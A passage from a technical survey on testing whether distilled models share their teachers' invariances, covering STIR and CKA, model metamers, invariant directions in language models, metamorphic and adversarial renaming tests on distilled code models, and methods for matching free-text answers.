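BERT-Medium leads BERT-Mini by 6 points on BERT-Base's pairs. If it also leads by 6 points on BERT-Tiny's pairs, general stability is enough to explain both results. If BERT-Mini catches up or overtakes it on BERT-Tiny's pairs, the two smaller models probably share invariances that BERT-Medium lacks. Rawal and Toneva found no such reversal in their Hard-SCoPE results, where larger targets tended to lead on both sets. Comparing the size of the lead on each set would show whether the smaller models had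 partly caught up.

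## Comparing internal representations instead of outputs

Hard-SCoPE and Soft-SCoPE use only a model's outputs. Their forerunner, STIR ("similarity through inverted representations"), compares the internal representations of image models. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its internal layers. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) introduced STIR in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. STIR finds pairs of images that the reference network represents almost identically, then measures how similarly the target network represents them.

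Identical representations are a stricter requirement than identical labels. If a network processes its input layer by layer, two images with the same representation at one layer will also match at every later layer and get the same label. But a network can give two images the same label after representing them very differently.

### Images that the reference represents identically

In this section, $m_1(x)$ is the reference's representation of image $x$ at a chosen layer, often the last one before the output. Nanda and colleagues call $x'$ an identically represented input if $m_1(x')=m_1(x)$. Exact equality is hard to achieve, so in practice they accept a small relative difference:

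$$\frac{\lVert m_1(x')-m_1(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert m_1(x)\rVert_2}\le\delta$$

The double bars with a subscript 2 denote Euclidean length, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. If the original image's representation is (3, 4), its length is 5. A found image represented as (3.1, 3.9) is 0.14 away, which gives a ratio of 0.028 and is within a tolerance of 0.05.

The search for such an image starts from random pixel values between 0 and 255. The program measures the distance between the random image's representation and the original's, then calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that distance. It adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats:

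$$x' \leftarrow x'-\alpha\,\nabla_{x'}\lVert m_1(x')-m_1(x)\rVert_2$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x'}$ measures how each pixel affects the distance, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. Nanda and colleagues found that scores were fairly stable across different random starts.

A small ratio can be misleading. Suppose the network added 100 to both numbers for every image. It would distinguish images as well as before, but the original would now be (103, 104), with a length of about 146. An unrelated image at (104, 101) would have a ratio of 0.022 and pass, although its ratio was 0.63 before the addition. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used almost the same search in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. To guard against such false matches, they accepted a found image only if it matched the original far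 better than random pairs of training images matched each other and the network gave it the original's label.

### Scoring the target with CKA

The tester runs the target on a set of originals $X$ and on the found images $X'$, and compares the two sets of representations. STIR is the average similarity over $k$ such sets:

$$\text{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'}\text{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

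CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, is a common measure of similarity between two sets of representations. In its linear form, the tester makes a table for each set by multiplying every image's representation with every other's, number by number, and adding up the products. Each table then records which images the network represents alike. After centring the tables so that every row and column averages zero, the tester calculates the cosine similarity between them:

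$$\text{CKA}(Y,Z)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the centred tables for the sets $Y$ and $Z$. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the tables have the same pattern.

If each representation is a single number, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Suppose the target represents four original images as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the corresponding found images as 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8. CKA is then 0.98. But CKA would be 1 if the found images were represented as 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the target labels everything below 2.5 a cat and everything above it a dog, each of those found images gets a different label from its original.

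This happens because CKA is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. That is reasonable when comparing two networks, whose internal coordinates are arbitrary. In STIR, both sets of representations come from the same network, so these differences can matter. A tester can detect them by also reporting the relative distance between the target's representations of each original image and its found image.

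STIR uses one network for both sets and never compares the two networks' representations directly, so their widths don't need to match. This helps when testing a small student model, whose layers are often narrower than its teacher's. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) used STIR to separate the invariances that a network learned during fine-tuning from those it forgot. If the original network is the reference, a low score for the fine-tuned one suggests lost invariances, and swapping their roles can reveal new ones.

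### Why comparing the networks directly is not enough

Researchers normally compare two networks' representations of the same images by computing $\text{CKA}(m_1(X),m_2(X))$. Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot measure shared invariance.

One problem with ordinary CKA is that it measures whether two networks arrange a set of images in a similar way, while invariance concerns whether a single network represents two different inputs in the same way. Invariance therefore has to be measured within each network before the networks are compared.

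Ordinary CKA also involves no intervention on the inputs, so it doesn't measure how a network responds when an input changes. Suppose every photograph of a boat in a collection also shows water. One network recognises boats by their hulls and another by the water, yet both may represent the collection similarly. The difference appears only when someone removes the water. This objection applies to any similarity measure calculated only on ordinary images, however good its formula.

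The third reason is that ordinary CKA is symmetric, so it gives the same value whichever network comes first. Shared invariance depends on the order, because a constant model has every invariance of a normal model, while the normal model lacks some of the constant model's.

### Two runs of the same network

Nanda and colleagues tested these arguments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One pair had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters the training images to cause errors and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. The table also includes a mixed pair, with one network of each kind. Each figure comes from 1,000 training images and is averaged over five runs. Where a cell has two figures, they are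 for the two directions.

| Target and reference | Ordinary CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same label from both networks on found images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 | 52.1%, 34.7% |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| Adversarially trained target, ordinary reference | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14.0% |
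| Ordinary target, adversarially trained reference | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 55.5% |

The two normally trained networks score slightly higher than the two adversarially trained ones on ordinary CKA, but much lower on STIR. The normally trained networks arrange the photographs in nearly the same way, but one responds to many changes that the other ignores.

The ordinary pair also provides a ceiling for an inheritance test, which is the score a second run of the teacher gets against the first. A distilled ResNet18 that scored 0.6 against an ordinary ResNet18 teacher would do about as well as a rerun of the teacher. With an adversarially trained teacher, the same score would be far below the ceiling of about 0.94. A score of 0.6 wouldn't mean that the student shared 60% of the teacher's invariances in either case, because STIR is a similarity score and doesn't count invariances.

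Nanda and colleagues used the last column as a check on STIR, and the adversarially trained pair scores well above the others on both measures. The two measures agree less in the other rows. The ordinary target with an adversarially trained reference has a STIR of only 0.509, but its labels match the reference's more often than the two ordinary networks' labels match each other, whichever one is the reference. With the roles reversed, STIR is 0.405 and 14% of labels match, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. A team that cares about a replacement's answers should therefore measure those answers, even if it can also compare the networks' internal representations.

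Similar robustness doesn't guarantee shared invariances either. Nanda and colleagues compared three methods of training networks to resist small pixel changes. The ResNet18s had similar accuracy on normal and attacked images, but STIR between networks trained by different methods was mostly around 0.5. STIR was much higher for VGG16, so the gap depends on the architecture as well as the training method.

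They also simulated developers retraining a deployed model as data comes in, adding 5,000 images at a time up to 45,000. STIR between consecutive versions rose with more data and then levelled off. In another experiment, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet34 shared many invariances when trained in the same way, although none of these networks learned from another.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) also point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that two networks can share invariances even if neither could use the other's representations, and that the reverse is possible. They test for both by stitching, which connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer. Ordinary stitching can make networks look similar even when they rely on different visual cues, but training the connecting layer on identically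 represented images revealed these differences. Adversarially trained and ordinary networks were also less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. All the networks were ResNet18s, so the experiments don't compare large models with small ones.

### When the search looks for the worst case

The STIR scores above come from images that a search found without considering the target. For the worst-case version, Nanda and colleagues changed the search to minimise

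$$\lVert m_1(x')-m_1(x)\rVert_2-\lVert m_2(x')-m_2(x)\rVert_2$$

The first distance keeps the reference's representation close to the original's, while the second pushes the target's representation away. Every score fell below 0.1. For the adversarially trained pair, the score in one direction fell from 0.939 to 0.078, although only the choice of images had changed.

A high average-case score, on Hard-SCoPE or any other test, means that the target ignores most of the sampled changes. The target may still respond to a change that the reference ignores, even on inputs where the target passed. Suppose each sentence has 20 replaceable words with five synonyms each, giving 100 ways to change one word. If the reference ignored all 100 and the target kept its label on 99% of them on average, with failures falling at random, the target would keep its label on all 100 for only about 37% of sentences.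 Real failures probably cluster on borderline sentences, which would raise that figure, but a tester can measure it directly by running both models on all 100 versions.

The collapse to below 0.1 probably overstates the problem for text, because the image search could set every pixel freely, while a synonym search has far fewer options. The formula also doesn't enforce the tolerance on the reference, so the search can accept an increase of 1 in the first distance if it gains 2 in the second. A tester should discard any image outside the tolerance before calculating the worst-case score.

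Nanda and colleagues set the worst-case score aside as too pessimistic for comparing models. That is reasonable, since the score barely differs between the pairs in the table, but the worst case still matters for applications such as moderation filters.

The size of the change needed to separate two networks' representations is more informative. Nanda and colleagues measured it as the average pixel distance between each original image and one that the two networks represented very differently. The distance was about 8.6 in both directions for the ordinary pair, and 17.1 and 16.2 for the adversarially trained pair. In the mixed pair, it was 19.3 with the adversarially trained network as the target and 7.4 with the ordinary one, even though STIR was lower in the first case. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network resist small changes of every kind, so the distance also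 reflects the target's general stability.

### Found images that look like noise

Feather and colleagues call the inputs they found model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They generated metamers from ten image-recognition networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People recognised fewer of the metamers made from later layers, and did little better than chance on those made from the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise to people, although the networks classified them as accurately as the originals. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options.

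Other networks often failed on the same metamers as people. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has some invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires. This fits the low STIR between two ordinary ResNet18s.

Such images are a poor guide to what users will notice when a team replaces a model, because nobody will submit them. They could be more useful for detecting inheritance, because separately trained models are less likely to share a quirk or a wrong answer than a useful invariance.

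How noisy the found images look depends partly on training. Of the changes Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable to people, but it did not close the gap between models and people, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the method to networks that process graphs.

A STIR score also depends on the search that produced the images, so testers should compare scores only if they used the same search. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and found images that late layers of ordinary networks represent much like the originals. Other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the originals. Feather and colleagues had tried several versions of their own search, but people still recognised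 the resulting images poorly.

### Invariant directions in language models

STIR doesn't transfer directly to text. Rawal and Toneva argue that working backwards from a representation would change a sentence in arbitrary ways and produce incoherent language, so they search through synonyms and typos instead. *Readout Representation* (2025) does work backwards from language models' representations, but to recover an input, which need not be a natural rewording. STIR also requires access to both models' internal layers, which rules out most commercial models.

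Two papers from the University of Nebraska Omaha start from paraphrases instead. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, used 1,400 base sentences, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 versions that change the meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one changed version asks about the national currency. They looked for directions $v$ in a model's representations that make this ratio large:

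$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v^{\top}S_{sc}\,v}{v^{\top}S_{sp}\,v}$$

The numerator measures how far representations move along $v$ when the meaning changes, and the denominator measures how far they move when only the wording changes. When the ratio is high, a representation's position along $v$ depends much more on meaning than on wording.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that these directions affect what a model produces, testing nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They replaced the part of a sentence's representation that lies along these directions with the corresponding part from another sentence. When the other sentence was a paraphrase, the model's prediction of the next token changed little, with a KL divergence of 0.034 to 0.052. When it had a different meaning, the divergence was 0.337 to 0.427.

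The paper also includes smaller distilled students, such as a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama taught by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It tests whether these directions can identify a student's teacher, but not whether the student ignores the same paraphrases as the teacher. Across the three reported groups of sentences, the method identified the right teacher 85.8% to 92.9% of the time.

Much of that success doesn't depend on invariance. Averaged over four teachers, the method identified 92.25% of distilled cases, while a baseline that used only the directions of greatest variation identified 81.25%. Five of the nine students started from the same model, Phi-3-Mini, so the results suggest that each teacher left a recognisable trace. Attributing that trace to the teacher's outputs would also require testing an independent Phi-3-Mini student. Several students have narrower layers than their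 teachers, and the paper's description of these students doesn't explain how the method compared representations of different widths.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, looked for a reusable set of 256 such directions in each of seven language models. They also report results for distilled versions, but each is the same model with a small trained add-on, so the experiment does not compare large and small models. A classifier trained on the original Mistral's representations identified the type of meaning change with 84.9% accuracy, and with 85.9% on the distilled version. Directions of greatest variation gave almost the same results (84.9% and 85.5%), so this stability is not specific to the invariant directions.

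Neither paper tests whether a small language model shares a large one's invariances, but their paraphrases could be used to do so without a gradient search. The tester would keep the paraphrases that the large model represents almost identically to the base sentence, using the relative tolerance and checking it against unrelated sentences. They would then measure how much the small model's representations differ within the same pairs, and compare the result with those for an independent student and a second run of the large model.

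## Tests on distilled models of code

It is much easier to be sure that an edit preserves meaning in computer code than in ordinary language, where a synonym or paraphrase always leaves some doubt. If a programmer renames a variable from `total` to `amount` everywhere it appears, the program performs the same steps on the same values. Some restructuring is just as safe. A `for` loop that counts from 1 to 10 does the same work as a `while` loop that starts at 1, adds 1 on each pass and stops after 10. A tester can use the rules of the programming language to prove that the two versions are equivalent, without asking people to judge.

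The rules have exceptions, though. If the loop contains `continue`, which jumps straight to the next pass, a careless conversion to `while` skips the addition and may never stop. Some names also have a special role. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, give an example in which a program renames `serialVersionUID` in a piece of Java code. Java looks for exactly that name when it saves and reloads objects, so the renamed version may fail to load data that the original saved, although the paper describes the change as trivial. The same example renames `param` to `escapeHtml`. This doesn't affect what the code does, but the new name suggests that the program has already made the text safe to display on a web page, which could mislead a human reviewer as well as a model.

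### Metamorphic testing

Software testers often don't know the correct output. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can run a sine program on 37 and 143. If the results differ, the program has a bug. For a model that labels code, the usual relation is that renaming a variable should not change the label. CheckList's invariance tests apply the same idea to text.

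*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviewed 45 papers that used this approach between 2019 and 2024. It found that the papers covered few tasks and programming languages and had no standard measures. The experiments on distilled models have the same limitations. They cover two labelling tasks, rename identifiers but don't restructure loops, and count changed labels in different ways.

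### One fixed renaming per program

In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella (2025) tested two teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT is a 2020 model with 125 million parameters, trained on code and its accompanying text. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture but was also trained on how values pass between variables. The students came from AVATAR, a distillation method that searches for a good small architecture and then trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities. Each student is 3 megabytes, while each teacher is about 500.

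In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of Java do the same thing, and in vulnerability prediction, it decides whether a C function contains a security flaw. For each test input, Panichella had ChatGPT-3.5 rename functions and their parameters by using synonyms or spelling out abbreviations. In one case, `ssd`, the name of a display object, became `display`. Panichella used a parser to check that the new code was grammatical and inspected a sample by hand.

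Every model therefore received the same renamed code. The table gives the number of inputs on which each model changed its label, out of 4,000 for clone detection and 2,732 for vulnerability prediction.

| | Teacher | AVATAR student |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 32 (0.8%) | 172 (4.3%) |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 45 (1.1%) | 115 (2.9%) |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 406 (14.9%) | 449 (16.4%) |
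| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 399 (14.6%) | 438 (16.0%) |

On clone detection, CodeBERT's student changed its label 5.4 times as often as its teacher, which Panichella reports as an increase of 440%. The student still kept its label on more than 95% of the inputs. On vulnerability detection, the students were only slightly less stable than the teachers, but the teachers were themselves unstable.

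Each of these students was a single model that AVATAR's developers had released. When Panichella repeated the distillation of CodeBERT for clone detection, a median of 129.5 labels changed per student, about four times the teacher's 32. The interquartile range was about 71 labels, so testing a single student doesn't reliably measure the method.

Panichella doesn't report whether teacher and student changed their labels on the same inputs, but the counts limit what Hard-SCoPE could be. In the first row, the teacher kept its label on 3,968 inputs. The student changed its label on between 140 and 172 of those, depending on how many of the teacher's 32 changes it shared, so Hard-SCoPE is between 95.7% and 96.5%. For CodeBERT on vulnerabilities, the same calculation gives a much wider range, from 80.7% to 98.2%.

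### Training a student on renamed code

Panichella also introduced MORPH, a distillation method meant to produce students that ignore renaming. It differs from AVATAR in two main ways.

The first is the training data, which includes both the original code and a renamed version. MORPH uses the teacher's output on the original code as the student's target for both versions, so the student imitates an idealised teacher whose output doesn't change under renaming. If the teacher gives a function a 0.80 probability of being vulnerable but would give the renamed function only 0.40, the student is trained to give 0.80 for both.

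The second difference is that MORPH chooses the student's architecture based on the number of changed labels as well as accuracy, size and the amount of computation. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains that there are far too many possible architectures to train them all. MORPH trains a sample and uses the results to predict the accuracy and the number of changed labels for the rest. Panichella estimates that the search would otherwise take 750 hours per student.

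The table gives the median number of changed labels over repeated runs.

| | Teacher | AVATAR students | MORPH students | MORPH without renamed training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 32 | 129.5 | 34.5 | 46 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 45 | 123 | 53 | 60.5 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 406 | 444 | 326 | 405 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 399 | 423 | 284 | 385 |

On clone detection, the MORPH students were nearly as stable as their teachers. They were also 6 to 7 points more accurate than the AVATAR students, which may account for some of their stability. On vulnerability detection, both kinds of student were about equally accurate, and the MORPH students were more stable than their teachers.

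This last result is good for users, but inheritance alone cannot explain it. The student changed its label on 326 inputs and CodeBERT on 406, so the student must have kept its label on at least 80 inputs where CodeBERT changed its own. CodeBERT had no invariance to pass on for those inputs. The renamed training code is a more likely explanation, since the student's advantage over CodeBERT almost disappeared without it. Panichella also fine-tuned CodeBERT itself on renamed code, without distillation, and the number of inputs on which its label changed fell from 406 to 245.

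### Attacks tailored to each model

*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) is a later study by the three researchers who gave the `serialVersionUID` example. It uses the same teachers and tasks, with students produced by AVATAR, MORPH and an older method, Compressor. On unmodified code, 11 of the 12 students were within 3 percentage points of their teacher's accuracy. The exception was AVATAR's student of CodeBERT on clone detection, which scored 93.1% against the teacher's 96.7%.

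Awal and colleagues then subjected the teachers and the AVATAR and MORPH students to three adversarial attacks. Each attack renames identifiers, meaning the names of variables and functions, and queries the model repeatedly in search of names that change its label. The attacks used only inputs that the model had labelled correctly. In one attack on the CodeBERT models for clone detection, the labels changed on these shares of the inputs:

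| Model | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT (teacher) | 16.9% |
| MORPH student | 33.2% |
| AVATAR student | 48.6% |

The difference between teacher and student was much smaller for GraphCodeBERT and for vulnerability prediction, and the student sometimes did better. On clone detection, a teacher did worse than its MORPH student under two of the attacks and worse than its AVATAR student under one.

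An attack is a much harsher test than a fixed renaming. Panichella's copy of CodeBERT changed its label on only 0.8% of the same kind of input, because the new names weren't chosen to fool it. The two tests can also rank students differently. With GraphCodeBERT as the teacher on the vulnerability task, MORPH's students changed a third fewer labels than AVATAR's under the fixed renaming, but Awal and colleagues found MORPH's student less robust than AVATAR's under all three attacks. Training on one natural renaming per program evidently doesn't protect a model against an attack that searches through many possible renamings.

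The team's earlier study suggests that other kinds of compression also make code models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It tested CodeBERT and two other models with four renaming attacks. Versions with some weights removed or stored at lower precision withstood the attacks better than the original in fewer than 23% of comparisons, and distilled versions never did. Awal and colleagues conclude that distillation reduces robustness the most. But the distilled versions were under 1% of the original size, while the others kept at least half their weights or stored them in 8 bits instead of 32. The greater loss of robustness could come from the smaller size alone.

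### Where the 285% comes from

In the abstract of the later study, Awal and colleagues report that students have an "up to 285% greater performance drop" under attack. This figure isn't in any of the paper's tables, and they don't show how they calculated it.

The "performance drop" appears to be the share of a model's correct predictions that an attack changes, which is also the share of its accuracy that the model loses. In the CodeBERT example, the teacher's accuracy would fall from 96.7% to about 80%, and the AVATAR student's from 93.1% to about 48%.

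That pair is the closest match to the headline figure of 285%. Dividing 48.6 by 16.9 gives 2.88, so the student's drop is 288% of the teacher's, or 188% greater. The paper's text describes this result as "approximately three times greater". The 285% is probably this ratio, or a similar one, reported as if it were an increase. The student is still far easier to fool than the teacher, but by a smaller factor than the abstract implies.

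### MetaCompress compares outputs on the same code

Awal and colleagues also propose MetaCompress, a set of four relations that should hold between a teacher and its student. The table gives the range of results across both teachers and all three distillation methods. The first three rows show how often each relation failed, and the last shows an average difference in accuracy.

| Relation | Condition | Clone detection | Vulnerability prediction |
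|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Both models give the same label | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| Probability divergence | The KL divergence between their probabilities is at most 0.5 | 3–19% | 0–31% |
| Confidence | Where the teacher's confidence is at least 0.9, the student gives the same label with confidence of at least 0.9 | 3–4% | 43–62% |
| Calibration | The two models are about equally accurate at each level of the teacher's confidence | 0.2–6.3 points | 1.6–14.3 points |

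None of these "metamorphic" relations involves changing the input, a difference from ordinary metamorphic testing that Awal and colleagues acknowledge. Both models read the same original code, so the results measure how close their outputs are but do not directly measure invariance.

Label agreement is the most informative of the four measures of closeness. The GraphCodeBERT teacher and its MORPH student were 60.8% and 59.7% accurate on vulnerabilities, but they disagreed on 36% of the inputs. Two models with those accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 48%. The student therefore resembled its teacher only somewhat more than an equally accurate but unrelated model would, which the 1.1-point accuracy gap doesn't show.

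The divergence threshold of 0.5 is hard to interpret. AVATAR's student of CodeBERT disagreed with its teacher on 29% of the vulnerability labels, but the divergence never exceeded the threshold. This can happen when both models are unsure. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the student gives 0.45 and 0.55, their labels differ but the divergence is only 0.02. The divergence can also exceed the threshold when the labels match. In an example from Awal and colleagues, the teacher is 99% sure of a label, the student is 51% sure of the same label, and the divergence is 0.62.

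The headline figure of 62% comes from the confidence relation, for AVATAR's student of GraphCodeBERT. It covers only inputs on which the teacher was at least 90% confident, and it counts a student prediction as a failure even if it matches the teacher's label with 89% confidence. The CodeBERT teacher never reached 90% confidence when predicting vulnerabilities, so the relation couldn't be tested on its students. Since GraphCodeBERT was right only about 61% of the time on this task, a less confident student may be an improvement.

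The calibration relation sorts inputs by the teacher's confidence and compares the two models' accuracy within each group. It doesn't use the student's confidence, so it doesn't measure the student's calibration. It does show whether the student loses accuracy where the teacher is most reliable, which could matter to a team that acts only on confident predictions.

### Rerunning the experiments as a shared-invariance test

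The attacks change the input, but they search for changes separately for each model. The AVATAR student's 48.6% means that an attacker can often find names that fool it. Nobody reports whether those names would also fool the teacher.

The student labelled about 3,720 of the 4,000 clone inputs correctly, and the attack changed its label on roughly 1,800 of them. Running the teacher once on each of those 1,800 renamed inputs would take little computation and would show how often the teacher kept its label. Each time it did, the tester would have found an invariance that the student lacks. The resulting list of failures would be useful, but it wouldn't provide a fair score or a fair comparison with an independent student, because the attack chose the names to fool this particular distilled student.

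Panichella's renamed datasets are better suited to computing a score because they are public and their names don't depend on any of the models being tested. The tester would run the teacher and student on the original and renamed versions of every input, then publish how often both models, only the teacher, only the student, or neither kept the same label after renaming. For CodeBERT on vulnerabilities, these counts would give a single Hard-SCoPE instead of a range of 80.7% to 98.2%. MetaCompress could provide the same information if the tester checked label agreement on the renamed code as well as the original, since both tasks have only two labels.

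To test for inheritance, the tester would also need an independent student and a second fine-tuning run of the teacher. Training an independent student is practical at this size. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) trained such students with 0.6 million to 124 million parameters and found that distilled students outperformed ordinarily fine-tuned ones. It compared task performance, but the same models could be scored on renamed code.

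MORPH's students are trained on renamed code, so the test needs one more control, an independent student trained on the same renamed code with the correct labels. If the two students are equally stable, the stability came from the data. If the MORPH student is more stable only on inputs where the teacher is also stable, the teacher probably contributed.

The tester could also use the teacher to search for pairs, as Rawal and Toneva did with synonyms. The attack programs already propose new names and measure how the model's probabilities change. The tester could reverse their goal to find the renaming that affects the teacher least, then run both students on the result. It would be sensible to exclude special names such as `serialVersionUID` and misleading ones such as `escapeHtml` from the search.

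### Comparing the words that models rely on

In *Compressed Models are NOT Trust-equivalent to Their Large Counterparts*, Rai, Shelke and colleagues (2025) also compare models on more than accuracy. They call two models trust-equivalent if they rely on the same parts of the input and their confidence is equally reliable. They compared BERT-Base with DistilBERT and three smaller BERTs on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing.

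Rai and colleagues used two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, to find the words that mattered most to each prediction. Both estimate a word's importance by removing words from the input in many combinations and recording how the model's output changes. To compare two models, they took each model's ten most important words and divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Among the comparisons with BERT-Base, the highest average score was 0.669, for BERT-Medium.

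They overstate the gap by interpreting this as a third of the important words being different. Two lists of ten with eight words in common contain 12 different words in total, which gives a score of 8/12, or 0.667, so the models shared about eight of their ten words. DistilBERT shared between seven and eight with BERT-Base on both tasks. Some overlap is expected by chance, since two random lists of ten from a 25-word text would share four words on average.

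A later version of the study reduces the lists to three words and adds Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 70-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models shared about one of their top three words according to LIME but about two according to SHAP, so the measured overlap depends heavily on the method. Rai and colleagues don't report how much two fine-tuning runs of the same large model would overlap, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the models comes from size.

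Their calibration results are mixed. On the sentence task, BERT-Base was at least 90% confident on 88% of the inputs and BERT-Tiny on only about half. In the later version, BERT-Tiny's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 68% smaller than BERT-Base's, but its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was 81% worse. Confidence differences this large could distort a Soft-SCoPE comparison.

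Deleting a word usually changes the meaning, so importance scores don't measure invariance to harmless changes. Two models can both rely on the word "funny" while only one changes its label when the word becomes "comic". But the scores could help a tester decide which words to change. A word that affects the student's output but hardly affects the teacher's is a good place to try a synonym, or a new variable name in code, because the student is more likely than the teacher to react to the change.

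## Testing models that generate text

Hard-SCoPE needs a label for each input, but many language models write their answers as free text. A model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Canberra" one time and "The capital is Canberra" the next. A program that compares the two strings will report a change even though the answer is the same.

The model may also reply differently to an unchanged question, because it usually picks each word partly at random. So if it replies differently to a reworded question, the rewording may not be the cause. If the model is behind an API, the tester may see only text, without the probabilities that Soft-SCoPE requires.

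### Deciding whether two answers match

For many tasks, a program can extract the part of the reply that matters, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the final number in a calculation. This works well if the program recognises every form the answer can take, but it is usually too strict for open questions. For example, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as the same answer, although their word-overlap score is 0%.

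Embedding similarity can match texts that are worded differently, but it tends to be higher when texts share words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing" scored 3.54 on embedding similarity, while "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi" scored 2.73. A judging model gave the first pair 1 and the second pair 5. Embedding similarity can also fail to fall when the meaning is reversed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two nearly identical sentences about grant funding, which had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence raised the similarity to 0.98.

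*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that many tests exaggerate this weakness. People usually negate a sentence by adding a word but restate it by replacing several, so the negated version shares more words with the original than the restatement does. The criticism is fair, but a model's two answers can also differ by a single "not".

The tester also has to choose a similarity threshold. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) set its threshold at 0.8124 using 50 paraphrases of each of 30 statements, aiming to count no more than 5% of paraphrases as new statements. The tester also needs examples of answers with different meanings, to check how many of them would score above the threshold.

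An entailment model estimates whether each answer follows from the other. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) combines the two directions with a geometric mean:

$$P(a\equiv b)=\sqrt{P(a\Rightarrow b)\;P(b\Rightarrow a)}$$

Suppose one answer is "Take ibuprofen" and the other is "Take ibuprofen with food". The second implies the first with probability 0.95, but the first implies the second with probability 0.10. The combined score is 0.31, so the answers count as different. That may be right for medical advice, but the same rule would penalise a model for adding a harmless detail to "Canberra". Long answers will often fail for this reason.

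A judging model can follow instructions about which differences matter, but the verdicts depend on which model and prompt are used. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a judge of 4 billion parameters with one of 235 billion and found an average difference of 1.4% in accuracy. The smaller judge was usually stricter about unexpected rewordings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of judging prompts, such as length and layout, and found none that consistently made judges agree more. The tester should therefore use the same prompt throughout and check it on pairs of answers that people have labelled.

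For an invariance test, the judge should compare the model's two answers. Most published judging prompts instead compare one answer with the correct one. If a model asked for the capital of Australia changes its answer from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", both answers are wrong, so a check for correctness would miss the change.

### How scoring can exaggerate instability

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. A common method of scoring multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Scored this way, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the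 instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judging model read Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

With a judge, the ranking of four open models also became more consistent across the instructions, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary, though. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent formulas, the correlation was about 0.96 with or without one.

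This is good evidence that a poor scoring method can make accuracy look unstable, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 sets of instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure for Gemma-2 was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. So even on ARC-Challenge, the answers to about one question in seven were right under some instructions and wrong under others, although overall accuracy barely changed.

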